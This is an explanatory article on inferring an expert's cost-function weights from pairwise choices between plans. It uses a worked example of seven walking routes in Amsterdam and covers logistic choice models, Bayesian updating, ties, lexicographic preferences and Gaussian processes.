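# Learning an expert's hidden cost function from pairwise choices between plans

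## Why an expert's cost function is inferred from choices

Some experts, such as mission planners and radiation oncologists, can say which of two plans is better but cannot write down the formula behind that judgment, called a cost function. A program can infer it by showing the expert two plans at a time and working out which formula would explain the choices. Planning software can then use that formula.

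A *plan* is a complete course of action, such as a walking route, a flight schedule or the motion of a robot arm. Roboticists usually call it a trajectory. A *feature* is a measured property of the plan on which its quality depends. For air cargo missions, to take one case, Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences*, used lateness, crew type, the quality of rest stops and flying hours. A *cost function* gives each plan a single number, lower being better, and its commonest form is a weighted sum:

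cost = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₙ × featureₙ

The *weights*, w₁ to wₙ, set how much each feature counts. A *pairwise query* is a question about which of two plans is better. Planners use the term cost, but much of the literature uses reward or utility, which people want to maximize. Cost is reward or utility with the sign reversed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms used in different fields.

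Planning software needs a single cost for each plan because it has to search. A delivery firm may care about duration, fuel and how well the driver knows the streets, and it may have exponentially many possible routes, too many for anyone to look through. Combining the features into one number (scalarization) lets an ordinary solver do the searching, and Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, call the weighted sum the simplest and most common way to do it. Setting the weights is the hard part. Only their relative sizes matter, because doubling every weight doubles every cost and leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, accordingly count n − 1 unknowns for n features, so two features leave one unknown.

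### Seven routes in Osdorp-Midden

For example, Speziali, Röpke and colleagues (*Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning*, 2026) computed seven routes between two points in Osdorp-Midden, a district of Amsterdam, while testing a route-planning algorithm for people with limited mobility. Each route has two features, its length in metres and the number of street crossings, so [603, 5] is a route of 603 metres with five crossings.

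Suppose a walker's hidden cost for a route is metres + w × crossings, where w is the extra distance she thinks worth walking to avoid one crossing. She is the expert here, since nobody else knows her w. If w = 50, a 603-metre route with 5 crossings costs 603 + 250 = 853 and a 703-metre route with 4 crossings costs 703 + 200 = 903, so she takes the shorter one. If w = 150, they cost 1,353 and 1,303, so she takes the longer one.

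One plan dominates another if it matches or beats it on every feature and beats it on at least one. The route [586, 6] would dominate an eighth route of 650 metres and six crossings, so no positive w could make that route the best choice. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no feasible plan dominates it, and the feature values of all such plans make up the Pareto front. All seven Amsterdam routes are on the front, because any route with fewer crossings than another is also longer.

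| Route [metres, crossings] | Extra metres compared with the row above | Cheapest when w is |
|---|---|---|
| [568, 8] | – | below 6 |
| [574, 7] | 6 | 6 to 12 |
| [586, 6] | 12 | 12 to 17 |
| [603, 5] | 17 | 17 to 100 |
| [703, 4] | 100 | 100 to 225 |
| [928, 3] | 225 | 225 to 407 |
| [1335, 2] | 407 | above 407 |

Avoiding the first crossing adds six metres to the route, and avoiding the last adds 407. Any w from 17 to 100 gives the same route, so a rough estimate of w is enough for this trip.

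The walker could pick from a short list of seven routes just by looking at them, but most planning problems have no such list. Knowing w also helps on her next trip, where the streets offer other trade-offs and the difference between 20 and 90 may decide the route. Defresne and colleagues build on this by assuming that a decision maker balances distance against fuel in the same way for different sets of stops, so one set of weights serves many problems.

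### Asking for the weights directly

The obvious shortcut is to ask the expert for the weights directly. Decision analysts, who advise on choices with several competing aims, have long tried this. In a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe two ways to get weights. A person either rates the importance of each feature or makes indifference judgments, from which the analyst calculates the weights.

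Ratings of importance are hard to use as weights because the right weight for a feature depends on its range. Analysts normally rescale each feature so that the worst value on offer becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. A weight then measures the value of going from worst to best, so it must grow with the gap between them. Across the seven routes, length varies by 767 metres and crossings by six. For a walker with w = 50, six crossings are worth 300 metres, so length should get about 72 percent of the total weight. Without the two longest routes, length varies by only 135 metres and crossings by four, which are worth 200 metres. Length should then get about 40 percent, although her w is still 50.

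When a feature's range changes, people adjust the weight they give it too little or not at all. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on three ways of eliciting weights. Direct importance ratings did not respond to the range. Trade-off judgments and swing weighting, in which people judge the value of moving a feature from its worst level to its best, did respond, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports too small an adjustment under both methods tested, though the bias was smaller when a regression produced the weights than when people gave ratios directly. Trade-off judgments are also imperfect in another way. Fischer found that they put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did, and an expert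 who compares whole plans is making trade-offs too.

Specialists who write such formulas professionally also do badly. They work in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 expert practitioners a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as much of the time as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The practitioners chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In 53 percent of cases, the best behaviour under their values differed significantly from what they had intended. They tended to score each situation in isolation, whereas the learning program adds up the rewards over time.

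In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning a simulated lunar lander's eight weights to match a domain expert's preferences, which were shown in 15 pairs of video clips. Five of them worked without a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and landers trained on the results touched down on the pad in 20 percent of test runs. The standard error was also 20 points, which with five people suggests that one set of weights worked nearly always and the other four almost never. The six who saw the agreement score made 44 changes on average, and their landers reached 63 percent. The groups were very small, and the participants were matching someone else's preferences rather than their own. Still, most of those without the score failed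 even though they could see which clips the expert preferred.

Knox and colleagues took nine reward functions for self-driving cars from published work and used them to compare two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. The researchers who designed those functions surely did not prefer the crash, and they would have seen the problem at once if they had compared the two trips side by side. Knox and colleagues conclude that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently but "sometimes easy" to judge one as better than another, which is the main reason to ask experts to choose between plans.

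### Demonstrations

An expert could also show the machine what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations the cost function under which they would be optimal. It can work well where good demonstrations exist. *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) describes a cost function fitted to experts' trajectories. The path planned with this function closely followed the expert's, apart from small oscillations in height.

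However, the demonstrations have to be close to optimal. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) argues that this is rarely so with robots, because remote control is awkward, a robot can have many joints to steer at once, and people have limited attention. Demonstrations can also be suboptimal because the expert doesn't know the alternatives. Suppose the Amsterdam walker has w = 50 but has always taken [703, 4] because she doesn't know about [603, 5]. A program that treated her habit as optimal would infer that w is at least 100. Asking her once to choose between the two routes would correct the mistake.

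Experts cannot give demonstrations for some systems. Nobody has flown a mission in an aircraft that is still being designed, but an experienced planner can compare two simulated missions. Bıyık's experiments included leg exoskeletons, whose wearers can say which of two gaits felt better but could hardly demonstrate what the motors should do.

Each comparison, however, provides little information. A choice between two plans yields at most one bit, while a demonstration records an action at every time step. Bıyık therefore selects each question for the information it is expected to provide, and starts with a few rough demonstrations before using comparisons to refine the estimate. In three simulated tasks, a single demonstration at the start made learning significantly faster. Demonstrations are therefore still useful where people can give them, even if they are imperfect.

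### The loop

Someone who knows the field first chooses the features, and software generates candidate plans, usually Pareto-optimal ones. The program shows the expert two of these plans and asks which one they prefer. The answer makes some weights more plausible and others less. For example, a walker who picks [603, 5] over [703, 4] probably has a w below 100, though people sometimes make mistakes. The program then selects the pair whose answer would most narrow the range of plausible weights and asks again, continuing until the expert wants to stop or further answers would no longer change the plan. Finally, the planning software minimizes the learned cost over all feasible plans, including those the expert never saw.

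Choosing the features takes more thought than it might seem. Shi and Knox suggest listing everything a person wants from the task and asking why each item matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both about saving time, which can be measured by trip duration in seconds.

### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory of paired comparison in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An observer judges, for example, which of two specimens of handwriting is better. The closer the two are in quality, the more often the verdict changes from one occasion to the next, so the frequency of each verdict measures the distance between them. *The Measurement of Value* recounts how Thurstone extended the idea from lifted weights and grey papers to social values, including the relative seriousness of offences. The method is laborious. Comparing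 every pair among twenty items takes 190 judgments, by the count in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that a single observer would ideally judge every pair several hundred times, which for twenty items comes to tens of thousands of answers.

Thurstone's scale has a separate value for every item. A weighted sum uses the same few weights for all possible plans, so an answer about two routes also gives information about routes that weren't in the question. This is much of the reason a handful of answers can now be enough. Describing options by weighted attributes came from decision analysis, where researchers also developed interactive procedures for eliciting the weights. According to Defresne and colleagues, Guo and Sanner listed the requirements for such a procedure in 2010: real-time questions, several attributes,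 low mental effort, tolerance of wrong answers, and as few questions as possible. From about 2011, researchers began to teach robots in the same way, by asking people which of the robots' behaviours they preferred. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had the program generate its own pairs of trajectories and ask about those whose answers would rule out the most weights.

Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought learning from comparisons to deep neural networks, and developers now train large language models with the same statistical model of choice. Those developers gather a great many labels from many raters and fit a network that forms its own features, whereas here a single expert answers only a few questions. The people with limited mobility whom the Amsterdam project interviewed were willing to go back and forth with the system only a couple of times, and in one of Bıyık's robot studies,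 a variant of mini-golf, each model learned from 15 answers. So few answers can determine only a few unknowns, which is why the features are usually known beforehand and the formula is usually simple. The result also depends heavily on the feature list and on one person's attention. If the walker dreads steep kerbs but the features cover only metres and crossings, no set of weights can express that, and if she misreads a map, there are no answers from other raters to offset the error.

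## How one choice changes the estimate of the weights

When the Amsterdam walker picks [928, 3] over [603, 5], she accepts 325 extra metres to avoid two crossings. If she has made no mistake, the only possible values left for her w are those above 162.5 metres per crossing.

The same thing happens with any number of weights. If metres have the weight w₁ and crossings the weight w₂, her choice means 928w₁ + 3w₂ < 603w₁ + 5w₂, or 325w₁ < 2w₂. On a graph with one axis for each weight, the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and with three weights it is a plane. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write the general inequality in terms of the difference between the two plans' features, because only this difference affects it. A choice between [1028, 4] and [703, 6] would have given the same information about w.

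Suppose she next picks [703, 4] over [928, 3]. She won't walk an extra 225 metres to avoid one crossing, so w is below 225. Any value between 162.5 and 225 makes [703, 4] the best of the seven routes that Speziali and colleagues computed, so two answers are enough to identify her best route for this trip.

With many features and answers, finding weights that satisfy all the inequalities at once is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, add a tolerance and a limit on the total size of the weights. Without a tolerance, the solver could satisfy every inequality by setting all the weights to zero, which makes all plans equally good. If someone judges two plans equally good, the program requires their scores to be exactly equal. They use this version,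 which assumes the answers contain no errors, when a language model compares the plans, but they assume noise for simulated human answers.

The linear program has two weaknesses. It returns only one set of weights even when many fit, as they do after the walker's first answer, when w could be 163 or 10,000. It also cannot handle mistaken choices. Suppose a walker with w = 50 mistakenly picks [703, 4] over [603, 5], which implies that w is above 100. Later she correctly picks [586, 6] over [703, 4], which implies that w is below 58.5. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so the solver finds no solution.

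### Slack for mistaken answers

A ranking support vector machine deals with contradictions by giving each answer a *slack variable*, the amount by which the weights may violate that answer's inequality. It then makes the total slack as small as possible. Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, use a program of this kind to learn costs for a digital twin, a software model that tracks a real system and makes decisions for it. If Aᵢ is the plan that the expert preferred in question i and Bᵢ is the other one, the program is:

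minimize s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N + penalty

subject to cost(Aᵢ) ≤ cost(Bᵢ) − m + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The margin m requires the preferred plan to win by a clear amount, and the penalty discourages needlessly complicated cost functions.

With a margin of 10 metres and no penalty, the mistaken answer of the contradictory pair now requires w to be at least 110, and the correct one requires it to be at most 53.5. At w = 53.5, the correct answer needs no slack and the mistaken one needs 56.5 metres. Any other w needs more slack in total, so the estimate is 53.5, which is close to the true 50 partly by luck. The routes in the second question, which was answered correctly, differ by two crossings, and those in the first by only one. Raising w by 1 from 53.5 therefore adds 2 metres of slack for the second answer and removes only 1 metre for the first. The estimate would have satisfied the second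 answer even if that answer had been the mistake.

Masti and colleagues tested their method on allocating COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. Their cost function is a quadratic formula whose coefficients come from a neural network, rather than a weighted sum. They used a formula to simulate the users' answers and deliberately reversed some of them. With 448 comparisons and no reversals, the learned cost function gave a better plan than the original one in about 48 of 52 situations, as judged by the formula that generated the answers. This fell to 45 with 20 percent of the answers reversed and to 19 with 30 percent reversed. With 1,344 comparisons, it was still 47 at 30 percent. Slack can therefore absorb many errors when there are hundreds of answers, but an expert who answers only 15 questions gives far fewer correct answers to outweigh the wrong ones.

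The program also gives no indication of how certain its estimate is. That takes a model of how often experts make mistakes.

### The logistic choice model

A *choice model* gives the probability that a person with a certain cost function picks a certain option. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. One way to derive it is to assume that the expert's cost function is fixed but that her impression of each plan varies from moment to moment. When she chooses, the appeal of plan A is

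−β × cost(A) + u_A

where u_A is a random error and β is a positive number. She picks A if it appeals to her more than B does, which happens when u_B is less than u_A + d, with d = β × (cost(B) − cost(A)).

Now suppose that the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that such an error is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). For a given u_A, she therefore picks A with probability exp(−exp(−u_A − d)). Averaging this over all values of u_A, and writing t for exp(−u_A), gives the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) from t = 0 to infinity. That integral equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so

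P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost(B) − cost(A))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, as *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) notes. After rescaling, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so it would be hard to tell from a few answers which is right. The logistic curve has the simpler formula.

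The noise parameter β sets how consistent the answers are. A larger β means less noise, so Bıyık calls it the rationality coefficient. If β is 0.01 per metre, the walker picks the better of two routes 52 percent of the time when their costs differ by 10 metres, 73 percent of the time when they differ by 100 and 95 percent of the time when they differ by 300. Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that both routes become equally likely to be chosen as β approaches zero, and that the errors disappear as β grows without limit, so each choice again implies an inequality between the two costs.

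In this model, only the difference in cost affects the chance of a mistake, which is not always realistic. The dominated route of 650 metres and six crossings costs 64 metres more than [586, 6], so the formula gives a 35 percent chance that the walker picks it. Few people would make such an obvious mistake. Other choice models include context effects, in which the options shown influence how a person judges each of them.

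### Updating the probabilities

With a choice model, Bayes' rule turns an answer into new probabilities for the weights:

posterior probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × P(answer if w is true)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We multiply the two numbers for each possible w, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so the results add up to 1.

Suppose the walker's w is 10, 50, 150 or 300, each equally likely before she chooses, and β is 0.01 per metre. She picks [928, 3] over [603, 5].

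| w | Cost of [603, 5] minus cost of [928, 3], in metres | Probability of her answer | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −305 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 50 | −225 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 150 | −25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 275 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The error-free method would have left only w = 300. Here w = 150 keeps a probability of 0.29, because a walker with that weight finds the two routes almost equally good and could easily pick either. A walker with w = 10 who gave the same answer would be choosing the worse route for them, by the equivalent of 305 metres.

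The result depends on β. With β = 0.1, the posterior would be about 0.93 for w = 300 and 0.07 for w = 150, with almost nothing for the other two weights. With β = 0.001, the four probabilities would range only from 0.22 to 0.29, hardly different from the prior. A program that assumes too large a β will therefore change its estimate too much after a single mistaken choice, while assuming too small a β will lead it to ask more questions than it needs.

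The prior also matters when there are few answers. The probability of the walker's answer keeps rising as w rises, so the w that best explains this one answer is infinite. Only the prior, which here stops at 300, keeps the estimate finite. When Bıyık starts with demonstrations, the prior comes from them and gives higher probability to weights that assign more reward to the demonstrated trajectories.

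The posterior after each answer becomes the prior for the next. If the walker now picks [703, 4] over [928, 3], the four probabilities become 0.06, 0.11, 0.41 and 0.42. If both of her answers are error-free, w lies between 162.5 and 225. None of the four candidates is in that range, so most of the probability is split between the nearest candidates on either side. In practice, the candidates should be much closer together.

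Multiplying in each answer in turn assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are known. Bıyık explicitly assumes that each response depends only on the current question and the weights. But real experts remember their earlier answers, which can influence their later ones. If the program repeated the first question and got the same answer, the probability of w = 300 would rise from 0.62 to 0.81. That increase is right if the walker judged the routes afresh, but not if she merely wanted to be consistent.

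### Why noise and scale cannot be separated

In the logistic formula, β appears only multiplied by a difference in cost, so doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A walker with weights of 1 for metres and 150 for crossings and β = 0.01 would have the same choice probabilities as one with weights of 2 and 300 and β = 0.005. Bierlaire shows that the data determine only the products of β and the weights, so no number of choices could distinguish the two walkers.

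The modeller therefore has to fix something by convention, which is called normalization. Setting the walker's weight for metres to 1 puts w in metres per crossing and β in units per metre. With enough answers, the modeller could then determine both.

Bierlaire describes the more common convention of setting β to 1, so that the size of the weights reflects how consistent the person is. If one planner's weights are all twice as large as a colleague's, the two may have the same priorities, with the first answering more consistently. Only the ratios between weights are therefore safe to compare. The choice of error distribution also changes the size of the weights. According to *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for SAS's statistical software, logit models fix the variance of the errors at π²/6, or about 1.6. Their coefficients are therefore about 1.3 times as large as those of a model with a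 variance of 1.

Bıyık and colleagues set β to 1 and require the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to be at most 1. This bounds the set of possible weights, but it also limits how consistent an expert can appear. If two plans differ by one unit in a single feature, no permitted weights can give either choice a probability above 73 percent. This limit therefore depends on the units of the features. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) rescaled each feature to have a variance of 1 before learning. They also show how to estimate β along with the weights.

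### Sampling the posterior

The update takes a few lines of arithmetic for four candidates, but eight weights with 100 possible values each would give 10¹⁶ combinations. Algebra can't simplify the calculation either, because the product of logistic curves and a typical prior does not belong to any standard family of distributions. Programs therefore represent the posterior by a sample of weight vectors, with more vectors where the probability is higher. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues used 100 vectors in their simulations.

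The usual way to draw the sample is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from some set of weights and proposes a random change. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, it accepts them. If they have a lower one, it accepts them with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old, and otherwise keeps the current weights. It repeats this many times and records the weights after each step. For example, after the walker's first answer, the algorithm always accepts a proposed move from w = 150 to w = 300, but accepts the reverse move 47 percent of the time (0.44 divided by 0.94). Because only the ratio matters, the program never has to compute the sum over all possible weights.

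Sampling after every answer makes the expert wait. Biyik and colleagues use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which adjusts the size and direction of its proposals as it runs, and replace the logistic curve with a simpler one. Weights that agree with an answer get a likelihood of 1, and for the others the likelihood falls exponentially as the disagreement grows. In the walker's case, the simpler curve would change the posterior to about 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.52. The order is the same, but w = 150 gets 0.40 instead of 0.29 because the curve hardly penalizes weights that disagree only slightly with the answer.

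The simpler curve is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. If the prior is log-concave too, so is the posterior, and it cannot have separate peaks where a sampler might get stuck. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues also used a log-concave distribution over the weights in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), and proved a limit on the number of rounds their method needs to converge.

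These samplers work well for a handful of weights but not for neural networks, which have far more parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method for neural networks.

### "About equal" answers

Sometimes neither plan seems better. A program that insists on a choice then gets something close to a coin toss, so many programs offer a third answer, "about equal". The model that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues use for it has a threshold δ, the smallest difference that the expert can perceive:

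P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β × (cost(B) − cost(A))))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)

With δ = 0, the third answer never occurs and the formula is the ordinary logistic one. The idea goes back to Rao and Kupper in 1967. They reasoned that some judges cannot detect small differences, so a judge declares a tie whenever the difference she perceives is below a threshold (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the square root of the product of the two choice probabilities. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it keeps the ratio between those two probabilities the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

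Bıyık, Palan and colleagues set δ to 1 in their main simulations. For the walker, with β = 0.01, this gives a threshold of 100 metres, and she would call two routes of identical cost "about equal" 46 percent of the time. Suppose she gives that answer when the program first asks her about [928, 3] and [603, 5]. If w = 10, 50, 150 and 300 were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities become 0.11, 0.21, 0.53 and 0.14. Her answer suggests that the two routes have similar costs, and so that w is near 162.5. A firm choice would only show which side of 162.5 her w is probably on, whereas "about equal" makes values far from 162.5 in either direction less likely.

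A simpler method keeps the Bradley–Terry model and counts a tie as half a vote for each plan. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) does this by coding a tie as 0.5, and it separately sets how much ties count. Half votes also favour weights that make the two costs equal, but less strongly. If the tie counted fully, w = 150 would reach 0.40 in the walker's case.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues simulated 100 users and compared learning from the "about equal" answers with discarding them. Using these answers sped up learning in three of four tasks (driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm) and made very little difference in the fourth. In another experiment, the program had to estimate each user's threshold. Providing the threshold helped, but offering the "about equal" answer was better than forcing a choice even when the threshold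 was estimated.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when training language models for translation and summarization. Adding pairs of texts with nearly equal quality made the results worse when the training method treated one text in each pair as the winner, but not when it treated the two as tied.

However, the simulated users produced their answers from the same formula the program used to interpret them, so "about equal" always meant what the program assumed. A real expert may also say "about equal" because she is tired, or because one plan is much better on one feature and much worse on another and she cannot decide how to weigh them. The plans' costs may then be far apart, and the update would shift the estimate towards the wrong weights.

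## Cost functions that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum adds the same amount to the cost for every unit of a feature. If the Amsterdam walker has w = 150, each crossing adds 150 metres to the cost of her route, whether it is the first crossing or the eighth, and whether the route is 600 metres long or 1,300.

But suppose she tires after 900 metres, so that every metre beyond that feels like three. She still picks [703, 4] over [603, 5], because neither route is long enough to tire her and the extra 100 metres are less than the 150 she would walk to avoid a crossing. On another trip, she picks a route of 1,000 metres and five crossings over one of 1,080 metres and four, because the extra 80 metres feel like 240. The first choice implies that w is above 100, and the second that it is below 80. A program that fits a weighted sum has to treat one of these choices as a mistake, although neither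 is. Her choices on the first trip alone would never reveal the problem, because each of the seven routes has the lowest weighted sum for some w.

A threshold is a more extreme case. If she cannot walk more than 1,000 metres at all, the metre that takes her past that limit outweighs everything else. Avoiding crossings may also have diminishing returns. Going from eight crossings to seven may be worth an extra 100 metres of walking to her, but going from three to two only 40. Features can interact, as when a steep kerb bothers her only on a busy road. She may also accept a detour of any length to avoid a flight of steps, which is a strict priority that no finite weight can express.

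Extra features can fix many of these failures. With "metres beyond 900" as a third feature, the tired walker's cost is a weighted sum again. But someone has to know beforehand that the cost per metre changes at 900 metres, and each new feature adds another unknown weight. Adding every square and pairwise product of eight features would add 36 weights.

### Comparing the most important feature first

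A lexicographic model ranks the features, and the better of two plans is the one with the lower value on the highest-ranked feature where they differ. If the walker ranks crossings first and metres second, she prefers [928, 3] to [703, 4]. She would do so however long the detour, because length matters only between routes with the same number of crossings. Of the seven routes, she takes [1335, 2].

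If no route is longer than 10,000 metres, a weighted sum with w = 10,000 gives the same choices, because crossings come in whole numbers. If she ranks metres first, however, no cost function can represent her preferences exactly. Each possible length would need its own range of costs to cover different numbers of crossings, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real-valued lengths than fractions.

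To learn a lexicographic model, a program has to find the order of the features. It can ask about two plans that differ on only two features, with each plan better on one. The answer shows which feature ranks higher, so if the expert makes no mistakes, the program can sort eight features with at most 16 answers. When answers conflict, the program can look for the order that agrees with the most answers. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, give an exact algorithm for this and a genetic algorithm that nearly matches it.

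The order in which features are compared can also vary. In a lexicographic preference tree, the result of comparing one feature can determine which is compared next. The walker might compare two routes by length if neither has steps, but by handrails if both do. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) counts the ability to rank options without giving them numbers as an advantage of such trees. This also makes planning harder, because the planner has no single number to minimize and must optimize the features one after another.

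Two routes rarely have exactly the same length, so a strict order that starts with length would hardly ever reach the second feature. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) therefore lets the expert ignore small differences. Its model has several cost functions in order of priority. Each has its own threshold, which works the same way as the one for "about equal" answers. The comparison moves on to the next cost function only if neither plan is clearly better on the current one. The program learns the cost functions, their order and the thresholds together.

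Thresholds can make preferences circular. Suppose the walker compares lengths first but ignores differences below 20 metres. She prefers [586, 6] to [574, 7] because it has fewer crossings and is only 12 metres longer. For the same reason, she prefers [603, 5] to [586, 6], which is 17 metres shorter. But she prefers [574, 7] to [603, 5], because a difference of 29 metres matters to her. No cost function can reproduce these preferences. A planner that keeps only routes less than 20 metres longer than the shortest, then minimizes crossings, would choose [586, 6], even though she prefers [603, 5] to it.

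Hüyük and colleagues tested their method on a simulated doctor who wants a patient's average white blood cell count to reach five and, once it does, wants the tumour as small as possible. After training on 1,000 comparisons generated by a formula, the method predicted 92.4 percent of new choices, compared with 89.1 percent for a single cost function. The 92.4 percent figure has a margin of 2.7 points over five runs, so the advantage is modest.

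Hüyük and colleagues also applied their method to real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. Each time a patient received an organ, they counted it as a preference for that patient over everyone else waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. The two features were need, based on how many days a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the days of life the organ would add. In the single weighted sum, one day of need counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need. In the lexicographic model, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. The researchers note that this fits the allocation procedure, which offers organs by how sick patients are and leaves doctors to consider the benefit when they accept or decline.

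### Quadratic costs inside a controller

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again. Its cost function is usually quadratic, a weighted sum of squares and products of features. The squares make the penalty more than double when a deviation doubles, and the products let one feature's effect depend on another's value. A solver can still minimize such a function quickly.

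In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learned such a cost, with 24 coefficients, for a controller that has to bring three masses connected by springs to rest by pushing the outer two. They generated 50 trajectories with randomly tuned controllers, paired them at random and fitted the coefficients with the logistic choice model. Despite the title, they used a formula instead of people to compare the trajectories, and the comparisons contained no errors.

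In the first test, the hidden formula was itself quadratic. In the second, it was lexicographic and ranked the trajectory that settled sooner higher, breaking ties by the smaller maximum force. The second rule has no exact quadratic equivalent.

| Comparisons | Quadratic rule: choices predicted | Quadratic rule: average cost (ideal = 1) | Lexicographic rule: choices predicted | Lexicographic rule: median settling time (steps) |
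|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random coefficients) | 82.6% | 1.83 | 83.2% | 10 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 | 90.6% | 16 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 | 93.6% | 9 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 94.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 | 94.2% | 8 |

More answers kept improving the result when the assumed form of the cost function was right, but accuracy stopped rising at about 95 percent when it was wrong. Better predictions also did not always mean better control. After 20 comparisons under the lexicographic rule, the learned cost predicted far more choices than random coefficients did, but the masses took longer to settle with it.

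The numbers of answers also understate how many an expert would have had to give. For each row of the first test, Krupa and colleagues trained 20 versions and kept the one that best predicted 500 further choices, which the expert would also have had to make.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reduced the number of comparisons. The group compared only trajectories with the same starting point, because a trajectory that starts near rest looks good whatever the controller does. That effect may explain why random coefficients had already predicted 83 percent of the choices in the earlier study. The program began with 20 random comparisons and then added 20 more. One version selected pairs that were both hard to predict and unlike earlier ones. A second version made new pairs by running its current controller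 against an older one.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues then compared each result with a controller trained on 300 comparisons, from 200 starting points. Against that controller, the lexicographic rule preferred the first version's trajectory in 101 cases and the second version's in 98, so 40 comparisons did about as well as 300. Again, a formula gave all the answers without error. At each step the program also trained two candidate controllers and kept the one with the better worst-case settling time. The researchers acknowledge that in practice a person would have to make that choice, so the expert would answer at least 60 questions.

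### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can model the cost without a fixed formula, assuming only that plans with similar features have similar costs. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the example of learning Alice's preferred home temperature from 19 comparisons. A Gaussian process can place her favourite temperature in the middle of the range, whereas a single weight on temperature would make warmer always better or always worse.

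The model treats the costs of any set of plans as jointly normally distributed, and a function called the kernel makes the costs of similar plans strongly correlated. For the Amsterdam routes, the correlation could be exp(−d²), where d² is (difference in metres / 200)² + (difference in crossings / 2)². Before the first question, every route has an expected cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the walker picks [703, 4] over [928, 3], and her impression of each route has a normal error with a variance of 0.1. The expected costs then become:

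| Route | Correlation with [703, 4] | Correlation with [928, 3] | New expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| [703, 4] | 1 | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| [928, 3] | 0.22 | 1 | 0.47 |
| [603, 5] | 0.61 | 0.03 | −0.35 |
| [1335, 2] | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The walker did not judge [603, 5], but its expected cost falls because it resembles the route she picked. The expected cost of [1335, 2] hardly changes, because it resembles neither of the routes she compared. With a weighted sum, we could also have inferred something about [1335, 2], since someone who won't walk 225 metres to avoid a crossing won't walk 407. The Gaussian process doesn't allow this kind of inference because it is more flexible.

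After an answer, the costs no longer exactly follow a normal distribution. Programs commonly use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable costs and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature at that point. They can repeat this after the next answer.

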